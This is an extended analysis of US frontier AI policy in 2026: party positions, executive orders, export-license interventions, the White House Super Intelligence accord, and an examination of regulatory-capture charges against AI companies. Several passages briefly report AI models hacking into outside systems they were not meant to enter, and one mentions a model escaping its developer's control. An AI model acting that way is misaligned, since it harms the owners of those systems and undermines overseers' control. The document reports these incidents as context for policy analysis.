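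The causes also produce one another. The July hacking alarmed employees, and news of it probably alarmed voters, who then put pressure on politicians. If Altman changed position because the hacking frightened his staff, then new evidence and employee pressure both explain the change. If either alone would have been enough, he would have changed position without the other.

Better evidence would come from situations where the causes would lead a leader to different positions. One example is Altman's support for national requirements in September, against the president's wishes. Another will come if the incidents stop or investors start to demand faster releases. An executive whose views follow the evidence should worry less if the incidents stop, but not if investors want faster releases.

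## How politicians divide, and how the Trump administration changed course

When Altman backed national requirements in September 2026, he defied the president but not all Republicans, who disagree about whether Congress should regulate frontier AI at all. Most Democrats who have taken up the subject want a law but disagree about how strict it should be.

| Politician | What they want | Government power to stop a release |
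|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (R) | Self-policing by companies; no state AI laws that burden them | No new power |
| JD Vance (R) | Cooperation with companies instead of regulation | Not stated |
| Mike Johnson (R) | A summit before any law; no moratorium | Not stated |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Slower development | Not stated |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | One national framework with yearly audits (July bill) | Yes, by suspension |
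| Josh Hawley (R) | Federal testing before release (2025 bill) | Yes |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on pace | Yes |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | Duties to test for catastrophic risks and report them | Not stated |
| Lori Trahan (D) | Independent verification under a federal regulator | Yes |
| Adam Schiff (D) | Approval before release | Yes |
| Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence | Yes |

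### Republicans

On September 13, Trump dismissed the latest safety warnings as the work of "a lot of negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Vance made the same case more gently two weeks later, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

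House Speaker Johnson was less committal. He said he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress doesn't yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first. He already had proposals to choose from, since eleven AI bills had cleared committee and were waiting for a House vote at the time.

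On AI regulation, Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, is closer to Schiff than to President Trump. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part in an Energy Department testing program. By the following September he was also investigating what he called AI's "existential risk".

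Obernolte and Maloy have both backed federal bills that would give the government real power over developers. Obernolte's July bill would override some state laws, while the draft that Maloy sponsors with two Democrats would let states go further. Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's September essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up. He didn't commit to any bill, and he was campaigning in a swing state seven weeks before an election, so his statement is better evidence of what he thought voters wanted than of how he would vote.

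### Democrats

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Basu reports that violators would face up to 20 years in prison under their proposal. Trahan, Schiff and Klobuchar assume that companies will keep building frontier models. Klobuchar has been working on the mildest of their plans with John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader in the Senate. That plan resembles the state transparency laws but also requires testing.

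Other Democrats have asked for something smaller or more immediate. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan committee on AI with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Basu wrote in September that Democrats agreed on the urgency but had no doctrine to match Trump's. That criticism is a little less fair now that several of them have written detailed bills, but the party hasn't chosen between those bills.

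Progressives also disagree about whether to stop companies from building data centers. The researcher Holly Buck argues that a moratorium would "simply change the geopolitics" of AI development, while the activist Aaron Regunberg calls it "the only leverage we have to force real democratic control", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Both could be right, because a threat to block construction is useful in bargaining only while companies find it hard to build elsewhere, and a moratorium that lasted for years would give them time to find other sites.

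Democrats agree more about state law. When Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill in November 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech", according to that month's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Trahan was a partial exception, since she accepted some preemption while working with Obernolte.

### From repeal to early access

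On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). He gave three officials, including David Sacks, 180 days to write an AI action plan. He also told them to look for measures taken under Biden's order that agencies could now undo.

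The White House published the plan in July 2025. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described it as a call to remove "onerous regulations". But even at its most hands-off, the administration used the plan to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers.

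In December 2025 Trump turned to state AI laws, signing Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge the state laws in court. Congress had already failed twice to block them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Officials of both parties objected, including California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to the December *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

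On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and decides which models reach it.
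3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix flaws in important systems such as power grids or banks.

The review covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that escaped its developer's control, would not qualify unless it was also good at attacking computers. Developers don't have to take part, and Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

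Trump signed the order without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Biden had required companies to report their test results, whereas they could decline Trump's review. Trump's review asked for more in one respect, because officials would use the model itself instead of reading the company's results. Given these differences, the article goes too far in describing the order as a full circle completed in 17 months.

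### The interventions of June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department required a license for the public distribution of a frontier model, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under the new review. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This didn't contradict the order's wording, which limited only what officials could do under one section of the order and left their powers under other laws unchanged.

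Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. Officials normally publish a rule that covers everyone who exports a product. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that sells access to a model online can't easily check every user's nationality, so a limit on foreign access can cut off Americans too.

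Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", Axios reported. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, wrote to Lutnick that the use of export law raised important questions for American competitiveness. On August 4, three days after the 60-day deadline for setting up the voluntary review, five Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), they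 asked which officials decide whether a company may release a model, and how a company can contest the decision. A company's own lawyers would ask the same questions, although the senators' party generally wants more oversight than Trump does.

### The split among Trump's technology allies

Some of Trump's best-known supporters in Silicon Valley had backed him because they wanted a hands-off policy on AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support in July 2024 and gave Biden's approach to AI as one of their reasons. Sacks supported Trump's campaign and then joined the administration. For a year and a half, the administration largely followed the hands-off policy they had asked for.

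Sacks, who had left his White House post by June, objected publicly, writing that Trump had been "exactly right" a year earlier to call for a pro-innovation strategy and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Elon Musk, the biggest backer of Trump's 2024 campaign from the technology industry, instead endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

Investors outside Trump's circle were divided too. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the AI party "now has a hall monitor who is also diluting the punch". He expected investors to value AI companies less highly if the government could delay their best products. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, called the government's involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety against broad access.

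Until 2026, an investor could want both light regulation and victory over China without having to choose. A model that is very good at hacking makes it harder to pursue both, because selling it openly gives America's adversaries the same ability. Officials who care most about security will want to hold such a model back, which will put them at odds with investors who care most about the commercial race and want to sell it.

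Sacks's side has a good argument against withholding American models. Axios reported that in two separate evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, keeping an American model from customers does little to stop attackers, who can use a Chinese one. The argument is weaker against giving defenders early access, because once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its software, no model can exploit that flaw. The evidence therefore supports the review in Trump's June order better than it supports the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

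### The accord of September 2026

By September, Trump was again resisting new rules. On September 29, he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). He also asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order places no duties on AI companies, but it may cause confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, which is what Sanders wants to ban. If Congress adopted Trump's term, it would also cover ordinary software such as spam filters, so a ban on superintelligence would need a very careful definition.

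The same day, six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft was not among the signatories. According to Mascellino, each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

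1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them

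The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into systems they weren't meant to enter. By then, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing such incidents.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. As Basu noted, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better monitoring wouldn't have helped if the executives ignored its results. A committee that hears directly from the safety team could overrule the executives, but only if its members were willing to confront the chief executive.

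These layers closely resemble the rules for corporate accounts, under which a public company has internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board audit committee. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress added a body to inspect the accounting firms and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has neither feature. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, though her own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards for auditors.

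### Who could enforce it?

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

A company that ignored the accord could still face legal trouble indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise of independent audits might count as deception if the company never meant to keep it. People harmed by a model could tell a jury that its developer had skipped precautions it had endorsed. And if a company wrote the four layers into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state could fine it for not following them, though Trump has tried to eliminate state laws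 of this kind.

On October 4 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so investors who want a hands-off approach to AI still have a sympathetic member on the task force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

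The task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on the accord's first dates, including a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors. Each company must also have an internal monitoring team by then, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Stan reported that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. There is no penalty for missing any of these dates, but they let outsiders ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is.

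### Is an informal request regulation?

Some people would say that a government request is a form of regulation, because regulation is whatever makes companies behave as the government wants. OpenAI changed the release of its main product when the White House asked, as it would have under a licensing law. It had good reason to comply, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Such requests can work like orders because the officials who make them often have formal powers over the same companies, including the power to grant export licenses, award federal contracts and bring consumer protection cases.

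The opposite view is that regulation requires a published rule that applies to every company in the same position, with a way to appeal. The June order offers no such protection, because Trump wrote that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. Officials who rely on requests can also favor a company they like over one they dislike, and outsiders may never learn why. A company with little to lose from the government's displeasure can refuse their requests.

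A practical way to judge whether each case was regulation is to ask what would have happened if the company had refused. Anthropic would have broken export law, and willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose. Commerce's letter was clearly regulation, although it applied to only one company. If OpenAI had refused, Commerce might have sent it a similar letter. OpenAI's delay is best described as government control without a rule. A company that broke the accord would probably suffer only bad publicity, so the accord is hardly regulation.

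The one real advantage of control without rules is speed. Officials acted within weeks in June, while Congress hasn't passed a frontier law in more than three years of discussion. But people who want oversight can't rely on such control, because the president can stop asking, as he largely did in September. People who fear an overbearing government should dislike it even more than a licensing law, which would at least limit what officials may demand.

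### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which will give them the power to pass AI legislation. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centers on electricity bills, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

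Some of the changes don't need Trump's agreement. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so Johnson can no longer hold back a bill in the House. They can also summon executives and officials and demand documents. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The five senators who wanted to know how the administration decides on releases will have a much better chance of getting an answer.

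Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so Democrats will probably need some Republican votes. Trump can then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Basu predicted in September that there would probably be no consensus on federal AI regulation until early 2029, whoever won the election. Transformer was later more hopeful, judging strong legislation much more likely than before, though it also noted that a bill would need Trump's signature.

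Sponsors could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defense bill. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto. Many Republicans voted against him because they wanted the rest of the bill, and some might do so again. Otherwise, Democrats would have to offer him something in return, most obviously the override of state AI laws that he has sought since 2025. Obernolte's July bill would give him part of that, but the newer proposals from Trahan, Schiff and Maloy would let stronger state laws stand.

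## Regulatory capture and the charge of self-interest

Several of the largest AI companies have asked Congress for a frontier AI law that would bind them. David Sacks and other opponents of regulation say the companies want it because it would hurt smaller competitors more. If these opponents are right, a bill deserves extra suspicion when Dario Amodei or Sam Altman supports it.

### What regulatory capture means

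Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued in that paper that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", though he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

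Stigler listed four things an industry may want from government: money, control over who can enter the market, action against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. An established company would often rather have control over entry than money, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. His examples include the federal aviation board, which hadn't let a single new major airline start since 1938.

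Stigler's most detailed evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited truck size and weight, and railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, he found that limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short, and looser where farmers had many trucks or the roads were good. The first two results fit his theory well. The third may also reflect the need to protect roads, since heavy trucks do more damage to bad ones. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the paper's five main weaknesses, and the trucking results support that criticism, because they show industries influencing a rule that also had a public purpose.

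Researchers now use the term more broadly. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy outcome as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By this definition, a company can capture policy by persuading legislators to pass a weak law or none, as well as by using a strict law to keep out rivals.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, whereas capture is one possible result. A company may lobby for a good law, and officials who know little about a technology need to hear from people who build it. Capture also differs from what economists call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) pointed out that a company can drive competitors out by making their business more expensive instead of cutting its own prices. An AI developer could do this without a government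 by buying up scarce chips, though a costly regulation would also work.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations and looked for ways to make them cheaper. He expected industry to be grateful, but some companies were afraid he would remove costly rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they remove legal competition for a day. Politicians can help the bootleggers while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

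The theory helps explain why some rules pass, but it doesn't show whether they are good, since closing bars may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit.

In "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", a section of his June essay on AI, Andreessen (2023) used "Baptists" for people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His "Bootleggers" include chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He expected the Bootleggers to get a cartel and the Baptists to wonder what had gone wrong. He repeated the argument on his firm's podcast in July, comparing calls to regulate AI to the campaign for Prohibition (Fortune, 2023).

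Andreessen's version is bleaker than Yandle's original, in which the Baptists get the closed bars they wanted. Yandle ended by observing that after a century of such campaigns, saloons still existed and were usually open on Sundays too. The comparison also fits AI developers poorly, because bootleggers ignore the Sunday law, while a frontier AI law would most burden the companies asking for it. The closest match in AI is someone who profits from a rule without having to obey it, such as a firm that sells AI audits.

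### Sacks against Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its policy chief, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" on October 13, 2025, two weeks after California's SB 53 became law with the company's endorsement. The essay described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks, then at the White House, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

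Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. He added that working with startups had helped persuade the company that a federal standard was needed. Amodei published a longer reply on October 21. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

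Amodei's reply is convincing for startups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic earns more when they do well. It doesn't cover startups that train their own frontier models, because those startups compete with Anthropic. The revenue threshold is a better answer for them, at least while they are small.

Sacks was right that Anthropic had influenced state law. But the many state AI laws on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring have little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe, so the company seems unlikely to be mainly responsible for them. Sacks also offered no evidence of the company's motive. Whether Clark's essay was fear-mongering depends on how dangerous AI is, which he and Sacks disagreed about.

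### The charge in four steps

The accusation that Sacks and Andreessen make can be written as a short argument:

1. Complying with a frontier law costs money.
2. Large companies bear that cost more easily than small ones.
3. Large companies know this.
4. So they ask for the law in order to hold back smaller competitors.

The first two steps are usually true, even of useful rules. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes, gives the example of drug regulation. Proving that a new medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and a large drug company can afford it far more easily than a small one, but few people would conclude that nobody should have to prove it. The third step is also a safe assumption, since these companies employ many lawyers and lobbyists.

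The fourth step doesn't follow from the others, which show that a large company could gain from a law but not that this is why it wants one. If that gain were the main motive, the largest companies should be the keenest on regulation. But Google and Meta, both far larger than Anthropic, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that large parts of the industry fought the bill "with all their might" even though it covered only a narrow class of models. Someone who believes the charge could reply that Meta publishes open models and so had more to lose. That may be true, but then a company's size doesn't predict its position, and the critic needs separate evidence about each company.

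### A worked example

Suppose a law costs every developer it covers $4 million a year for staff, lawyers and reports. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three companies, first if the law covers everyone and then if it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. **All the figures are invented** except the $500 million threshold, which comes from SB 53.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
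|---|---|---|---|
| Very large developer | $20 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Startup | $20 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the threshold, the law would cost the startup a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as it would cost the very large developer, and might well put the startup out of business. The threshold removes the startup's costs and gives it a tiny advantage, so a company that wanted to crush startups would be foolish to ask for a law that includes it.

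The challenger still pays 33 times the share of its revenue that the very large developer pays. It also faced a jump in costs as it grew, since a company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million newly owes $4 million, a fifth of the extra $20 million. Neither effect is likely to decide which companies survive, because two-thirds of one percent of revenue is a small burden for a business that can afford to train frontier models.

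Stigler observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. A threshold that exempts startups may therefore reflect their political strength as well as a sensible judgment about where the danger is.

### What remains of the charge

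The threshold doesn't help much when the main burden is delay. Suppose a license takes six months. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a challenger waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and must still pay its staff. It might have to raise more money on bad terms or sell itself to a larger company. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

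Large companies can also gain from what a law requires. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up. This plausibly describes the transparency laws. That motive is a weak reason to oppose the laws if the practices are good, but a good reason to ask whether a bill leaves out precautions that its corporate supporters have never taken.

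A threshold that is not based on sales may cover a challenger early. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would cover a developer with almost no revenue if it spends enough on AI research. This makes sense for safety, because a lack of customers does not make a model less dangerous.

The charge of self-interest is weak against a transparency law with a high revenue threshold and considerably stronger against licensing. It is stronger against Amodei now that he has asked for a government power to block releases than it was when he was defending SB 53.

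### Interests on the other side

People who oppose frontier rules have interests too, and some are much larger than the cost of compliance. If a chipmaker sold AI developers $50 billion worth of processors a year, and limits on the pace of development cut those orders by 5%, it would lose $2.5 billion in annual sales. That is more than 600 times the $4 million that the law in the example costs each developer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has at least as clear a financial reason to argue against new laws as Amodei has to argue for them.

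Investors in startups gain if their companies can train and sell models without waiting for anyone's approval. They also gain from cheap open models to build on, which is one reason Andreessen Horowitz has defended them. Publishers of open models may find safety rules harder to satisfy than competitors that keep their models closed.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source developers throughout SB 1047. The paper also points out that "open source" has no settled definition in AI, so a company can use the label to qualify for lighter rules without giving outsiders much of the transparency the term suggests. Google had earlier urged the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law largely did so. These requests may have been good for research and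 small developers, as supporters of open models say, but they were also good for the companies that made them.

Abiri goes further and argues that the case for deregulation persists because it serves powerful interests, namely companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, including Andreessen's in 2023, because these accusations seem to serve the accuser's interests.

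In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) uses the risk of capture to argue against new technology laws in general. He reasons that a few big companies will probably shape any such law, because they care intensely about its details and ordinary voters hardly care at all. He would leave most problems to courts applying general rules about fraud and injury. But companies that can shape a law can often block one too, so if voters don't pay attention, the absence of a law may reflect the industry's wishes as much as the contents of a law would.

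Industries outside AI may also try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others, and that these groups could press a central AI regulator to protect them. They would be using regulation much as the railroads used truck limits. The danger is serious for an agency that supervises every use of AI, but smaller for one that may act only on catastrophic risks, because it could do less to protect these groups' income.

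### Does a motive matter?

A conclusion can be true even if the person arguing for it stands to gain. An umbrella seller has an interest in saying that it's raining, but anyone can look out of the window. People can check most arguments about frontier rules in the same way. Amodei argues that competition discourages caution, and Huang argues that the market rewards caution. Both arguments rest on premises that people can check without trusting either man.

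Motives matter more when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose that a researcher says an unreleased model is dangerous, and that listeners initially think this is as likely as not. If she has nothing to gain, she might say so 80% of the time when it's true and 10% of the time when it's false. Her statement should then raise their estimate from 50% to about 89%. If she gains from sounding the alarm, she might say so 90% of the time when it's true and 60% of the time when it's false. The same words should then raise their estimate only to 60%. (These percentages are also invented.)

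So a speaker's interest usually makes testimony less valuable, but not worthless. Listeners should ignore a statement completely only if they think the speaker would have made it whatever the facts were. If a tester with no stake in the company confirms that the model can break into a network, the company's motive for saying so no longer matters much.

The speaker's interest also has to be clear. By November 2026, Clark had an estimated fortune of $21.3 billion, so he has a very large interest in Anthropic's success. But a frontier law could help or hurt that interest, since it might hold back Anthropic's rivals or delay the products that made him rich. His fortune could explain either support for a law or opposition to it, so it is poor evidence of his reasons for either position.

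### What researchers have found

Academic work on industry influence gives more support to the fear that companies will weaken rules than to the fear that they will use strict ones against competitors. For an early study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. The experts were mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews.

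Two of those three doubted it. An economist at a think tank said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps small companies out. An executive at another think tank said that companies hadn't yet succeeded in selling their products, so they weren't trying to use regulation to protect their position. The economist's point is still good, but the executive's is out of date, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect.

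The experts thought companies mainly exert influence by deciding what policymakers talk about, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence on academic research in 10. Some described companies steering officials toward technical details, where the companies have the advantage, or presenting their own voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for a law. Even so, most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study is more useful as a list of kinds of influence to look for than as a measure of how common they are, since it rests on only 17 interviews. It also left out company employees, so it probably missed the companies' best defense.

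Yew and Judge examine the technical work itself. They borrow a distinction from law professor Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about software that helps people escape the law. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules. A developer that trains on synthetic data, for instance, may be able to argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person. Others help change future rules, and Yew and Judge place open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques in this group.

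Their best example is evaluations. Companies describe these tests as rigorous when they ask the public to trust their voluntary safety policies, but as immature when a legislature proposes to require something. In his 2024 comments on SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two claims are compatible, because a company can revise a flawed test next month while a statute may last for years. They are also convenient for companies, since together they support voluntary policies now and postpone binding ones. But Amodei has since asked for mandatory testing, which he would have had no reason to do if he only wanted to keep the rules voluntary. Yew and Judge do not say that the safety techniques fail, and they do not measure how often companies use them this way.

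Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, warns that AI safety rules are themselves vulnerable to capture, which is closer to what Sacks and Andreessen fear. By contrast, a larger project by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to influence public debate and research, and the evasion or disputed interpretation of existing law. The arguments that most often accompanied them are all used by opponents of regulation: that it stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires something else. But the count partly reflects a broad definition. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't captured a regulator unless officials let it do so because of its influence.

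The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), is somewhat favorable to companies. It tested whether businesses overwhelm federal agencies with technical evidence when the agencies ask for public comments on AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and some others, they used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

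Businesses cited less than most other organizations. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also did not cite themselves unusually often. Of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

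This is good evidence against one theory of how capture works, but it leaves others open. Trade associations represent businesses, so companies may leave the well-documented arguments to them. A company with real influence may also not need to cite sources if its executives can meet the officials in private. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they draw on many kinds of source, which is too generous, since a determined advocate can find plenty of sources for one side. Tran and colleagues also couldn't test whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the requests haven't led to one.

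## Tests for telling principle from self-interest

Studies of a whole industry's lobbying can't explain why one executive supports a rule. Nobody can observe a motive, and sincere people may also profit from the position they take. Outsiders can instead look at what leaders give up, when they took their positions, what they ask lawmakers for and how they run their own companies.

### Five tests

| Test | Question | Main weakness |
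|---|---|---|
| Cost | Does the position cost the speaker anything? | The cost may be an investment in reputation |
| Timing | Did the speaker hold it before it paid? | A farsighted speaker may see the profit coming |
| Text | Do the speaker's bills and lobbying match the speeches? | A draft may be a compromise, and most lobbying is private |
| Conduct | Does the speaker already follow the rule? | A company may be unable to afford it until its rivals must follow too |
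| Substitute | Would someone with the same interest and no such principle say the same? | The answer is a guess about an imaginary person |

A costly signal is an act that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold it. Political donations usually don't qualify, however large, because people with purely commercial aims also fund campaigns. Good publicity can also offset a real sacrifice. If a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual sales gives up a $200 million contract, and the publicity raises its other sales by 1%, it has lost almost nothing. The best evidence of sincere belief is a loss that is immediate and nearly certain when any benefit is doubtful.

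The timing test is unfair to people who change their minds for good reasons. It is also of little use for judging someone who founded a company because of a belief, since the belief came first but the company now profits from it.

Comparing speeches with bill text is probably the most useful test in practice, because only the bill can become law. But leaks are selective, so a company whose confidential draft reaches the press will look worse than a rival whose draft stays secret, even if the rival's draft is weaker.

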